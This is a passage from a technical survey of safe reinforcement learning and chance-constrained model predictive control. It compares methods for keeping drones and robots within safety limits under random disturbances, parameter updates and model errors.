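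In *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to the whole run. Their example uses 750 sampled disturbance sequences and computes the deviation over the run for each. They use 250 of these to estimate the typical spread at each step. For each of the other 500, they find the largest deviation at any step, measured in units of that spread. The margin is the 451st smallest of these 500 values. The largest deviation in a new run, measured the same way, is equally likely to take any of the 501 possible ranks, so the run stays within the margin at every step with a probability of at least 451/501, or 90%.

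This applies the earlier argument about the 19 gusts to whole runs, and it avoids Boole's inequality. With two state variables and 120 steps, combining Boole's inequality with Chebyshev's would require a margin of 49 standard deviations, whereas fewer than four would be enough if the deviations were normally distributed.

Vogel and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated inverted pendulum with linear dynamics. It had to keep the pendulum within its limits over 100 steps with a probability of at least 90%. In a version with noisy measurements, the pendulum stayed within its limits in 99% of 1,000 runs. About 92% of the deviations stayed within the margin, close to the required 90%, so the margin was nearly exact. The share of safe runs was higher because the controller steered the pendulum toward a point well inside its limits. However, the guarantee requires exactly known linear dynamics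 and, like the guarantee for Sun and colleagues' controller, covers the probability calculated at the start of the run.

Wang and Gros take a different approach, which in principle also works for nonlinear systems. At each step, their controller estimates the probability that the old plan would still complete the mission safely from the measured state. The new plan's probability of success must be at least a fixed share of that estimate. If the share is 99% and a gust has pushed the drone to a position from which the old plan has only a 90% chance of success, the new plan needs at least an 89.1% chance. The old plan always meets this requirement, so the controller always has a plan it can use.

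In their simulation, the first plan had to be safe with 98% probability and the controller replanned ten times, so the whole mission was safe with a probability of at least $0.98\times0.99^{10}$, or 88.6%. Over 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% were safe, which shows how cautious the sampled constraints were. The main limitation is that every plan has to reach the end of the mission. That was easy with 11 steps, but the first plan for a five-minute drone flight would have 3,000 steps.

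### Remembering whether the run has failed

Cordiano and colleagues avoid long plans by doing most of the computation before the run. They start from dynamic programming, which works backwards in time to find the best action in each state. It requires costs that add up over time, but the safety indicator for a whole run (1 if safe, 0 if not) is the product of the indicators for each step, because a run is safe only if every step is safe. The current state alone also does not show whether an earlier step was unsafe.

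Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, restored the additive form by adding a whole function to the state, which makes the problem very hard to compute. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, showed that a single bit of memory is enough for a run of fixed length. Cordiano and colleagues extend this to runs without an end by adding three variables to the state:

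$$\xi_{t+1}=\xi_t\,\mathbf 1(s_{t+1}\in C),\qquad \psi_{t+1}=\xi_t-\xi_{t+1},\qquad \phi_{t+1}=\gamma\,\phi_t.$$

The memory $\xi$ starts at 1 and drops to 0 for good at the first violation. The variable $\psi$ is 1 only at the step where that first violation happens. The third variable, $\phi$, starts at 1 and stores how much the discount factor $\gamma$ has reduced the weight of costs so far. It is needed because the cost is discounted over time while the risk is not. For a drone that leaves the corridor at step 3, returns and leaves again, with $\gamma=0.95$, the variables are:

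| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the corridor | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| $\xi$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\psi$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\phi$ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The values of $\psi$ add up to 1 in a failed run and 0 in a safe one, so their expected sum is exactly the probability of failure. With $\psi$, the run-wide chance constraint becomes an additive one:

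$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\psi_t\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

### Setting the price of a failure

The next step replaces this constraint with a price. Each failed run costs an extra $\lambda$, and the learner looks for the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(\phi_t\,\ell(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\psi_t\big)\Big]-\lambda\varepsilon.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary RL problem without constraints. The price is a multiplier in the same sense as the multipliers that MPC solvers compute, and the algorithm adjusts it by dual ascent:

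$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(p-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $p$ is the failure probability of the current best policy and $\eta$ is a step size that shrinks over time. Suppose the limit is 10%, the price is 100 and $\eta$ is 200. If the policy fails in 25% of runs, the price rises to 130, and the next policy will be more careful. If it fails in only 4%, the price falls to 88. Each starting state has its own final price, which stays the same throughout the run. If no policy can meet the limit from some starting state, the price there grows without bound.

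Cordiano and colleagues prove that, under the usual conditions, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the original. They also state that the procedure converges to a single deterministic policy that is optimal and within the risk limit. This second result is less secure because they assume rather than prove that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge.

The policies may keep changing even after the penalty for failure converges. Suppose one policy has a cost of 0 and fails in 16% of runs, while another has a cost of 12 and fails in 4%. With a penalty of 100, both have a total of 16. Just below 100, the riskier policy is better and the update raises the penalty; just above, the safer policy is better and the update lowers it. The penalty converges to 100, but the policies keep alternating. Schmid and colleagues allow for this case by choosing between two policies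 at random before the run. Here, a fair coin would give a 10% risk at an average cost of 6, which neither policy achieves alone. An engineer who wants a single policy should therefore check its risk separately, even if the values are exact.

### Learning the values before the run

For continuous states, neural networks have to approximate the values. One network, $\hat W$, estimates the remaining cost after a failure, when safety no longer affects the objective. The other, $\hat J$, estimates the cost of a run that is still safe, including the penalty for failure. It takes the penalty as an input, so one training process covers all penalty values.

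Training uses a known model $f$ and a set of sampled states. For each state, the algorithm tries many actions, simulates random disturbances for each one, and computes the cost of the step plus the average value of the next state. That value is $\hat J$ if the next state is safe and $\hat W+\lambda$ if it is not. The lowest total becomes the new training target for $\hat J$, and the process repeats.

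At the start of a run, the controller finds the price that maximises $\hat J(s_0,1,\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon$. From then on, it solves only a one-step problem at each step:

$$\min_a\;\phi\,\ell(s,a)+\mathbb E_w\Big[\mathbf 1(s^+\in C)\,\hat J(s^+,\gamma\phi,\lambda)+\mathbf 1(s^+\notin C)\big(\hat W(s^+,\gamma\phi)+\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $s^+$ is the next state. This resembles the one-step controller of Airaldi and colleagues, but it has no barrier constraints and accepts any risk that is worth its price.

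### A unicycle and an obstacle

Cordiano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated unicycle that moves 0.8 units per step, with the controller setting only its direction. The unicycle starts above a wide rectangular obstacle and has to reach a target below it, with at most a 10% chance of ever hitting the obstacle. Random disturbances shift it by up to 0.3 units per step along each axis. For comparison, they also tested a sampled MPC scheme with 25 disturbance sequences and a six-step horizon. They ran each controller 200 times from the same starting point, for 30 steps each time.

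| | Learned values | Sampled MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the obstacle | 4.5% | 17% |
| Average discounted cost | 528.3 | 672.0 |
| Average time per decision | 0.01 s | 2.94 s |

The learned method hit the obstacle in 9 runs, compared with 34 for MPC, a difference too large to be chance. It also had a lower cost and was about 300 times faster. Of the two, only the learned method would be fast enough for a drone that needs a new action every tenth of a second.

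But the task was hard for MPC. The free space around the obstacle is not convex, so Cordiano and colleagues divided it into three rectangles and had the solver assign every predicted position to one of them. With 25 sequences and six steps, this takes 450 binary variables. They limited the solver to 10 seconds. It often reached that limit near the obstacle, and they then used a plan that might not have been optimal. A six-step horizon was also too short to find a way around the obstacle, so they first sent the unicycle to an intermediate target on the left.

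The MPC scheme also had too few samples for the 10% limit. Even in a convex problem, 25 samples would guarantee only that a plan with six decision variables has an average risk of at most 6/26, or 23%. Guaranteeing 10% would take 59 samples. Cordiano and colleagues acknowledge that 25 were too few and that more would have increased the computing time. The 17% failure rate is therefore what MPC achieved within a computing budget, and does not contradict the theory behind it.

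The learned method was also less reliable than it appeared from the single starting point. Cordiano and colleagues ran it 500 times from each of 185 starting points around the obstacle. The failure rate was at most 10% from 168 of them, between 10% and 20% from 11, and above 20% from 6, with a maximum of 71%. Chance could explain why some of the 11 exceeded the 10% limit, but not why the 6 did. A unicycle that moves 0.8 units against disturbances of at most 0.3 can always steer away from the obstacle from those points, so the failures must come from errors in the learned values. Cordiano and colleagues suggest training on more samples near the obstacle. An operator would have to find the starting points with high failure rates by testing, because no theorem limits the networks' error.

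A guarantee is possible if a grid replaces the networks. For a related problem, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, prove a limit on how much safety the grid approximation can lose. Halving the width of the cells roughly halves this limit. It also multiplies the number of cells by four with two state variables and by 64 with six, so the approach is practical only for systems with few state variables.

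### Low costs from failed runs

Once the unicycle has hit the obstacle, the learned policy no longer avoids it and takes the lowest-cost route to the target, through the obstacle if necessary. This is optimal for the problem as stated, since a run can fail only once. Cordiano and colleagues attribute the policy's lower cost to this behaviour, but it can explain only a small part of the difference from MPC. Even if the 9 failed runs had zero cost, the other 191 would have averaged 553, still 18% below the MPC average. Most of the gap probably comes from the handicaps of the MPC scheme, such as its intermediate target and limited solver time.

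The incentive can be much stronger in other tasks. Schmid and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with 60% probability while moving as little as possible. The standard policy often left the robot near the start, because staying there used hardly any energy. On a map with a narrow gap in the obstacle, the average movement penalty was 0.68 for failed runs and 16.23 for successful ones.

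Their remedy is to minimise only the cost of safe runs, on the grounds that saving battery is of no use if the quadcopter crashes. On that map, this lowered the cost of successful runs to 14.31, and the remaining failures mostly happened while the robot was attempting a risky shortcut. Over four maps, the cost of successful runs fell by between 1% and 24%. The average cost over all runs rose, so a comparison based on that average would have favoured the policy that gave up. For the same reason, the comparison between learned values and MPC would be more informative if it reported the cost of safe runs separately.

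### Making online sampling faster

Supporters of online sampling can reply that the 2.94 seconds depends on the solver and formulation. Tran, Nguyen and Nghiem (2026), in *Learning-enabled Acceleration of Scenario-based Model Predictive Control*, split the planning problem into a small piece for each scenario and time step. A computer can solve the pieces in parallel, then adjust the solutions until they are consistent with the dynamics and a common plan. This normally requires solving each piece many times. Tran and colleagues instead train a small neural network to approximate a smoothed version of the cost, whose gradient gives each piece's solution directly.

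They tested the method on a simulated local power grid that uses a battery to respond to changes in demand and solar power. The table compares its average time per decision with that of two standard solvers, IPOPT and MadNLP:

| Scenarios | Horizon | IPOPT | MadNLP | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 steps | 202 ms | 226 ms | 42 ms |
| 100 | 48 steps | 1,879 ms | 6,046 ms | 355 ms |
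| 10 | 96 steps | 439 ms | 713 ms | 92 ms |
| 100 | 96 steps | 4,632 ms | 11,216 ms | 548 ms |

The method was 5 to 8 times as fast as IPOPT, and its cost stayed within 0.1% of IPOPT's. It took between 0.06 and 0.1 milliseconds per predicted state. At that rate, the drone's 200 gust sequences over ten steps would take between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, which is slightly too long, and they could take longer because a drone has more state variables than a battery. The speedup matters little for the grid, which needs a decision only every 15 minutes.

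The test also does not involve the kind of constraint that matters for safety. Demand and solar power affect the cost, but the battery's charge depends only on the chosen actions, so it is the same in every scenario. The method requires a convex problem, so it cannot handle the unicycle's obstacle as formulated. The test therefore shows that online sampling can be several times faster, but not that it would have outperformed the learned values in the comparison.

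Reducing the number of scenarios can save even more time in linear problems. For the first plan in Wang and Gros's simulation, the simple sample-size formula gives about 2,480 disturbance sequences. Each must satisfy 44 limits, which makes about 109,000 constraints. As in the two-state system, the controller needs only the most restrictive sample for each limit, so the solver handles 44 constraints, as many as in MPC without disturbances. Vogel and colleagues go further by using samples to set the margins before the run, so they sample online only to estimate the cost.

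### When the obstacle moves

The strongest argument for planning online is that constraints can change. If someone parks a trolley in the corridor, an MPC scheme can include it in the next plan, a tenth of a second later. The margins of Vogel and colleagues remain valid because they depend on how far gusts push the drone, not on where the walls are. The controller only has to subtract them from the new free space. A sudden change can still leave the controller without a feasible plan, since the proof that one always exists applies only to constraints known in advance.

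With the method of Cordiano and colleagues, the network $\hat W$ would remain valid, but $\hat J$ depends on the old obstacle and would need retraining. Schmid and colleagues report how long such computations can take for a two-dimensional robot. Computing a policy on a grid took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, and finding the right value requires several such computations. Reinforcement learning took 91 to 132 minutes. A designer could train the network with the obstacle's position as an additional input, but this would only cover the kinds of obstacle the designer anticipated, and each new input makes the values harder to learn.

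## Whether safety survives exploration and parameter updates

The guarantees for a step or a run apply to a controller that follows its own plan and keeps its parameters fixed. But a learner sometimes departs from the plan to see how well a different action performs, and then changes the controller's parameters.

### Exploring inside the constraints

The simplest way to explore is to add random noise to the action. Suppose the wall constraint limits the drone's acceleration toward the wall to 1 metre per second squared, and the policy's action is exactly 1. Noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative then breaks the constraint half the time, however small the noise is.

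Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, put the noise into the MPC objective instead. In a one-dimensional version, with a preferred acceleration $\theta$ and a random number $q$, the controller solves

$$\min_u\;\tfrac12(u-\theta)^2+q\,u\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\le 1,$$

and the solution is $u=\min(1,\theta-q)$. With $\theta=1$, a draw of $q=0.3$ lowers the action to 0.7, while $q=-0.3$ leaves it at 1. The random term changes which action is cheapest but leaves the constraint in force, so every exploratory action satisfies it.

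They compare the random term, which takes one optimisation per action, with two alternatives. The controller could draw noisy actions until one is safe, but checking each action means solving an optimisation problem. It could also give each safe action a probability that falls exponentially with its predicted cost, but drawing a single action from that distribution usually takes many optimisations.

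### A bias in the policy gradient

Q-learning can use these exploratory actions directly. Policy-gradient methods need more care because they estimate how the cost changes with the action, and the usual estimate assumes that exploratory deviations average to zero. This assumption fails near a constraint. With $\theta=1$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 for $q$, half the draws leave the action at 1 and the other half lower it, so the average deviation is $-0.04$.

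This matters because the learner's value estimate is always slightly wrong. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 joules too low. The learner fits a line through the origin to the extra cost of each deviation, so this constant error makes the fitted slope about 4 joules per unit of acceleration too low ($0.5\times0.04/0.005$, where 0.04 is the size of the mean deviation and 0.005 is the mean squared deviation). With symmetric exploration, the same error would cancel.

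In the second part of the paper, Gros and Zanon (2019) correct for this by subtracting the average deviation before fitting. They also rescale the deviations to make up for directions in which a constraint leaves little room to explore. They prove that, with both corrections, the estimated gradient becomes exact as exploration shrinks to zero.

Policies that are random by design have a related problem. In the example, half the probability is on the single value $u=1$, so the probability density that the gradient formula requires does not exist there. Gros and Zanon replace the hard limit with a smooth penalty that rises steeply near it. With the penalty $-\tau\ln(1-u)$ and $\tau=0.01$, the value in their simulations, draws of $0.3$, $0$ and $-0.3$ give actions of 0.67, 0.90 and 0.97. Every draw gives a different action and all of them satisfy the constraint, but the policy is somewhat more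 cautious, with the undisturbed action falling from 1 to 0.9.

The gradient can still be wrong if learning also changes the constraints or the model. If the preferred acceleration is 1.5, for example, the limit holds the action at 1. A small random term then never moves the action, so the data contain no information about whether a tighter or looser limit would be better, even though updating the safety margin changes that limit. Gros and Zanon advise keeping $\tau$ above zero in such cases. They have not examined how large the error is when a designer leaves the corrections out, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. The compromise discussed earlier, learning only the costs and keeping the model and constraints fixed, largely avoids the problem.

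### Updates that respect the recorded disturbances

The controller needs to stay safe after each parameter update as well as during exploration, because an update can remove the margin that made exploration safe. Zanon and Gros (2019) address this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* with a controller that plans for every disturbance in a bounded set $W$ instead of for sampled disturbances.

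Suppose $W$ allows sideways shifts of up to 3 centimetres per step, and feedback removes a fifth of any deviation at each step. The planned path must then stay 3 centimetres from the wall after one step, 5.4 after two, and 15 in the long run. A smaller $W$ would give the drone more room, so a learner rewarded only for saving battery could increase its reward by making $W$ too small.

Zanon and Gros therefore turn each update into a constrained problem. They compute every past disturbance $w_i$ as the difference between the state that occurred and the state the linear model predicted. If $W$ consists of all $w$ with $Gw\le g$, the learner solves

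$$\min_\theta\;\psi(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G\,w_i\le g\;\text{ for every recorded } w_i,$$

where $\psi$ is the usual learning objective, such as the squared temporal-difference error, and $G$ and $g$ are among the parameters in $\theta$. (The update also has to keep the costs bowl-shaped.) If the recorded shifts range from 2.1 centimetres to the left to 2.6 to the right, learning may shrink $W$ to that range but no further.

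A drone that records ten disturbances a second soon has too many constraints, but only the outermost points matter. These are the corners of the convex hull of the data, or in one dimension, the largest and smallest values. The controller can discard a new disturbance if a small linear program shows that it lies inside the hull. This works only while the model stays fixed, because changing the model changes the calculated value of every past disturbance.

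In the first simulated example, the system has a position and a speed, each limited to between $-1$ and 1. The true disturbances fill an octagon, which the learner must cover with a four-sided set. The learner started with an overly cautious set and shrank it. When the target moved to the position limit, the learner reshaped the set to fit more tightly at the corner that determined the margin there, which reduced the long-run margin by about 0.019. In the second example, an industrial evaporator, the learned set grew, yet the system could operate closer to its target, so the best set for a task is not always the smallest.

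Both examples show that the learner can adapt the set while covering all the data. Zanon and Gros do not compare costs or violations with those of an unrestricted learner, so the examples give little evidence of how much safety the restriction adds.

Gros and Zanon impose the same restriction on policy-gradient steps. Their simulated system had to stay inside a circle of radius 1 while the learner adjusted its model, costs and disturbance set. The cost fell and the trajectories stayed inside the circle, even though the learned model did not approach the real one. The test was fairly easy because the random noise never exceeded 0.005, while the initial set allowed disturbances of 0.1 in each direction, which left room for the model's errors.

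### What finite data can guarantee

Zanon and Gros prove that the probability of ever violating a constraint is at most $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the probability, given the data, that $W$ covers every possible disturbance. They do not calculate $\eta$, which they consider difficult in general, and they note that no finite data set can raise it to 1 without further assumptions.

After 1,000 independent observations of a one-dimensional disturbance, the probability that at least one of the next 1,000 falls outside the observed range is about 75%. Such a disturbance need not cause a violation, because it may exceed the range only slightly or occur while the system is in the middle of the corridor. But if the disturbances are Gaussian, the observed range will keep growing without limit as more data are collected.

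When a disturbance falls outside $W$, the controller enlarges the set immediately. If the largest shift so far was 2.6 centimetres and a new one measures 2.8, the long-run margin grows from 13 to 14 centimetres. A plan that settles 13.5 centimetres from the wall then no longer qualifies, and there may be no other plan that does.

An ordinary parameter update can also leave the planning problem without a solution. Zanon and Gros suggest rejecting such an update, reducing the step size until a solution exists, or adding the existence of a solution as a constraint on the update. This did not happen in their simulations.

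### Confining learning to parameters that are probably safe

The robust method needs a fixed linear model and treats everything the model leaves out as disturbance. For a strongly nonlinear system, $W$ may become so large that hardly any plan qualifies. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2023) presents a method that learns directly which controller parameters lead to safe episodes, without modelling the disturbances.

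After each episode, they record the parameters $\theta$ and the worst value of each constraint, which is positive if the drone broke it. A Gaussian process then predicts the worst value for parameters nobody has tried, with a mean $\mu(\theta)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(\theta)$. An update must satisfy

$$\mu(\theta)+\Phi^{-1}(p)\,\sigma(\theta)\le0$$

for every constraint, where $p$ is the required probability of safety and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the normal quantile. For $p=0.9$ the quantile is 1.28. If the process predicts that the drone will stay 5 centimetres inside the limit, with a standard deviation of 3, the left side is $-1.2$ and the update passes. With a standard deviation of 5 it is $+1.4$, and the learner has to look elsewhere.

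In the test, a simulated quadrotor flew to a target through winds that differed with altitude. All eight physical parameters in its model started about 20% wrong. The learner could adjust only two of them, the gravity constant and the vertical thrust coefficient, plus a safety margin. Airaldi and colleagues ran each version 100 times for 50 episodes. The two restricted versions had 57% and 64% fewer unsafe episodes than the same learner without the restriction. One of them started without data and the other with five data points from earlier simulations. Both also learned faster. With or without the restriction, the final cost was about 20% above that of a controller with a perfect model.

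This is a substantial improvement, but the 90% is only a target. When no update meets it, the algorithm lowers $p$ until one does, as happened early in training in the version without data. The requirement also applies to each constraint separately, so with two independent constraints the probability of satisfying both could be as low as 81%. The method assumes that the parameters alone determine whether an episode is safe, so a new starting point or target would make the old data less relevant.

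The Gaussian process also relies partly on unsafe episodes to learn which parameters are unsafe. The quadrotor started with a controller that broke its constraints, so it had no safe parameters to fall back on. Airaldi and colleagues suggest starting from parameters already known to be safe, which would suit a real drone much better.

### Learning the barrier without losing it

The 2025 controller of Airaldi and colleagues has a simpler restriction, keeping every decay rate $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Whatever rate the learner chooses in that range, an action that satisfies the barrier condition leads from a safe state to a safe one. The learner can change the terminal cost freely because it does not appear in the constraint.

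The one-step sample-size bound also holds after an update, since it does not depend on the parameter values, but the controller has to draw its samples independently of those values. If it uses the same small archive of recorded gusts to train the parameters and test the plans, the learner can adapt to the archive, and passing the test becomes weaker evidence that a plan is safe in the next gust.

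However, the restriction does not ensure that such an action exists. In the earlier braking example, an update from $\rho=0.2$ to $\rho=0.7$ would satisfy the restriction but could leave the controller without a solution one step later. In still air, a drone that uses its full allowance has to decelerate at $\rho^2h/\Delta t^2$, where $\Delta t$ is the time step. With a margin of at most one metre and a maximum deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, $\rho$ could not exceed 0.2. A range based on the actuators' limits would therefore protect the drone better than the range from 0 to 1.

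### Why a solution now does not ensure one later

Robust MPC achieves recursive feasibility by reusing the old plan. After applying the first action, the controller can keep the remaining actions and add one from a simple controller that holds the system inside a terminal set. The old plan's margins left room for every disturbance in $W$, so the new plan satisfies the constraints. The proof requires that $W$ is bounded and the parameters stay fixed.

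With sampled gusts, the argument fails even in mild weather. The controller draws new samples at each step, and half the time the largest new sample exceeds the largest in the previous batch. The old plan was checked only against the old samples, so it may be unsafe under the new ones. A real gust can also exceed every sample, and if gusts are unbounded, one can push the drone to a place from which no action is safe. A controller that plans only one step ahead has no remaining plan to reuse.

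Airaldi and colleagues therefore assume that a solution exists at every step. As they note, this assumption is standard in the field but may look restrictive. It does not hold at a corner of the safe set in their two-state system, so in practice they rely on slack variables.

### What the solver can buy with slack

In the 2025 experiment, the objective penalizes slack at 1,000 per unit but averages this penalty over the 32 samples, so breaking the constraint in one sample adds only $1000/32\approx31$ per unit. If moving the plan one unit further from the limit would add 10 to the rest of the objective, the solver satisfies the constraint in all 32 samples. If it would add 50, the solver breaks the constraint in the most restrictive sample, even though a plan that satisfies it in every sample may exist.

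Adding samples makes this worse. A run-wide risk of 5% over 12 steps would require 4,300 samples, and with that many, violating the constraint in one sample adds a penalty of only 0.23 per unit. At a marginal cost of 10, the solver then violates the constraint in about 43 samples, or 1% of them, whereas the target allows a risk of only 0.42% per step. As the number of samples grows, this share approaches the marginal cost divided by the penalty before averaging. A designer can prevent this by summing the penalties instead of averaging them, which keeps the penalty per sample at 1,000.

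Even a large penalty on slack cannot prevent a violation when every action breaks some sampled constraint, so the theorem for the hard-constrained problem does not carry over unchanged. The resulting policy is "by construction safe up to some probability", as Airaldi describes it, only at steps where all the slack variables are zero. The solver returns their values along with the plan, so an engineer can easily check them, but Airaldi and colleagues do not report how often any were nonzero.

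They defend soft constraints by arguing that no controller can rule out violations under unbounded noise, so a formulation that has no solution after a violation is impractical. They also argue that it is "beneficial for the RL agent to violate constraints occasionally" and receive a penalty, because it then learns to distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour.

The first argument is convincing. The second depends on how much harm a violation does. In a simulator or a slightly overheated room, the learner can learn from a violation with little harm, but a drone that hits a wall may be too damaged to fly again. The learner can also get such information without a violation. In the method of Zanon and Gros, a gust recorded in the middle of the corridor shows how much room the drone needs near the wall, provided that gusts are similar in both places.

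### Restoring a feasible plan

A controller can avoid dead ends by requiring each plan to end in a set of states from which safe continuations exist. Without a bound on the disturbances, a designer can estimate such a set from sampled runs, as Rosolia and Borrelli did. A small share of states still left their set later, so an estimated set makes dead ends rare but does not rule them out.

Another option is to keep a backup plan. The safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger follows the rest of its last certified plan when it can't find a new one. A one-step controller could do something similar if it still computed its cost over one step but used a longer trajectory to check that the drone can stop. Stopping takes three steps in the earlier example of the drone near the wall, so each sample would need several predicted states instead of one. Predicting them would use up part of the computing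 time that the learned terminal cost saved. The backup would protect the drone only against gusts no worse than those it was tested on.

If no safe plan exists, the controller can still avoid trading safety for battery life by first finding the smallest possible total slack, then minimising the objective among plans that need no more slack than that. This follows Fiacchini and colleagues' proposal to loosen constraints as little as possible. It takes two optimisations per step and gives the controller an action to execute, but it does not restore the original guarantee.

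The protections in this section therefore differ in what supports them:

| Protection | What it rests on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory actions satisfy the planned constraints | Construction | The solver uses slack |
| A learned decay rate keeps the next state safe | Construction | No action satisfies the barrier condition |
| Robust MPC finds a plan at every step | Construction, for disturbances inside $W$ | A disturbance falls outside $W$, or an unchecked update removes the solution |
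| A sampled plan satisfies the barrier condition under a new gust | A probability set by the number of samples | The solver uses slack, or the samples are not independent of the parameters |
| Updated parameters are safe | A target probability of 90% per constraint | The algorithm lowers the target |
| A constraint with slack holds | A penalty | Breaking it is cheaper, or unavoidable |

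## What happens when the samples come from a wrong model

The sample-size theorems hold for any distribution of gusts, as long as the controller samples from the distribution that produces the real ones. In practice, the samples come from old records or a learned model, and the real gusts may follow a different distribution.

Let $P$ be the real distribution and $Q$ the sampled one. Their total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Leaving the corridor is one such event, so for any plan

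$$P[\text{violation}]\;\le\;Q[\text{violation}]+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

More samples improve the estimate of the first term on the right, but they do not change the distance.

Suppose the controller keeps the planned path 1.645 standard deviations of the sampled gusts away from the wall. If the gusts are normally distributed and the samples are right, the risk is 5%. Otherwise it can be much higher:

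| Real gusts compared with the samples | Real risk | Limit from the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 5% | 5% |
| Spread 1.5 times as large | 14% | 24% |
| Mean half a standard deviation closer to the wall | 13% | 25% |
| Both | 22% | 29% |

A controller that has to pass every sample becomes more cautious as the number of samples grows, but the real risk falls more slowly than the stated risk. If the real spread of the disturbances is 1.5 times the modeled spread, a stated risk of 5% is really 14%, 0.5% is really 4.3%, and 0.05% is really 1.4%, which is 28 times the stated risk. Each tenfold increase in samples cuts the real risk only to about a third.

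### Errors that build up over the horizon

A model that is slightly wrong at each step can be far off at the end of a plan. Suppose its prediction of the drone's position is off by an extra 1 centimetre at each step, always in the same direction. After ten steps, the total error is 10 centimetres if earlier errors persist unchanged, 4.5 centimetres if feedback removes a fifth of the accumulated error at each step, and 26 centimetres if the system amplifies it by a fifth. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the basic challenge of learning with a model, because one-step predictions may look accurate on average while the rollouts distort the estimated values enough for the policy to exploit the model's flaws.

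*Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control* (Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much one-step prediction error an MPC scheme with a learned terminal cost can tolerate and still settle near its target. The limit shrinks by a factor of $L$ for every step added to the horizon, where $L$ bounds how much the real system can amplify a difference between two states. With $L=1.2$, a ten-step controller tolerates only about a fifth of the error that a one-step controller does. This is another reason to use a short horizon, as Airaldi and colleagues do. However, the proof assumes a formally verified terminal cost, and verification is hard for systems with many state variables.

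How a model is trained also matters. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt a published learned simulator of a four-legged robot and trained one version to predict the next state from a recorded one and another to continue from its own predictions. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the first version's error was 5.9 times the second's on recordings held out of training. On two of the ten recordings, the first version was worse than predicting the average state. Yet it was slightly better at predicting a single step over short stretches, so one-step accuracy is a poor way to choose a model for long plans.

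### Networks that agree on the wrong answer

Disagreement within an ensemble is meant to reveal where the model is unreliable, but it can be low where the model is wrong if all the networks have the same gap in their training data. Suppose the drone has only flown down the middle of the corridor, where the air is calm. Five networks trained on those flights may all predict a drift of 1 or 2 millimetres per step beside the wall, where the real drift is 2 centimetres.

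Singh measured how large this problem can be in the simulator's successor, which penalises a policy where five networks disagree. If the disagreement were a well-calibrated standard deviation, 68% of errors would be smaller than it. Only 16% were at the first step, and only 4.6% at 100 steps. To reach 68%, the disagreement would have had to be 6.6 times as large at the first step and 31 times as large at 100 steps.

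The spread among the five networks is too small partly because 89% of their parameters are identical. The code also feeds their average prediction back to all five at every step, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. In Singh's own models, training the networks separately added another six percentage points. Even with these changes, the spread is still too small.

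Each network's predicted variance had a different fault, collapsing toward zero during training. The training loss amounts to the squared error plus the variance, so it is lowest when the variance is zero. The loss in PETS avoids this by penalising variance that is too small. Singh found the faulty loss in only one of 13 public code repositories, where it was optional, so this error may be uncommon.

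The disagreement was still useful for ranking, since its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90 at 100 steps. A planner could use it to decide which of two rollouts to trust more, but not to set a safe distance from a wall. The results come from one robot walking on flat ground, and Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on safety is unknown.

Ensemble disagreement can fail even to rank prediction errors correctly. *BCPPO* (2026) studies an ensemble that predicts safety costs instead of next states. Removing certain states from the training data raised, from 59% to 75%, the chance that the networks disagreed more about an unfamiliar state than about a familiar one. But disagreement became little or no better at ranking the actual errors, apparently because all the networks learned from the same biased targets.

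### Rare gusts and persistent gusts

A model can have the right mean and spread and still be wrong about extreme gusts. Suppose the sampler assumes a normal distribution, but real gusts follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. A margin set for a 5% risk is still adequate, because the real risk is 4.4%. But keeping the total risk of a five-minute flight at 5% requires a per-step risk of about one in 60,000. For that risk, the normal distribution gives a margin of 4.15 standard deviations. Real gusts would exceed it about once in 660 steps, or four or five times per flight.

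Singh found the same pattern in the learned simulator. Rescaling the spread separately for each prediction length brought coverage at one standard deviation close to 68%, but at two standard deviations and 100 steps, coverage was still 84% instead of 95%. A correction that works for ordinary errors can therefore leave too small a safety margin for the large errors that cause crashes.

Gusts that last longer than the model assumes are harder to notice, because each gust may look right on its own. If 25 gusts each push the drone sideways, with a correlation of 0.8 between one and the next, the standard deviation of their total is 2.7 times as large as it would be for independent gusts. A margin set for a 5% risk under independence then has a real risk of 27%. Ensembles such as PETS and PECTS draw fresh noise at every step, so they leave out this persistence unless the state includes information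 that reveals the current wind.

### Conditions that change after training

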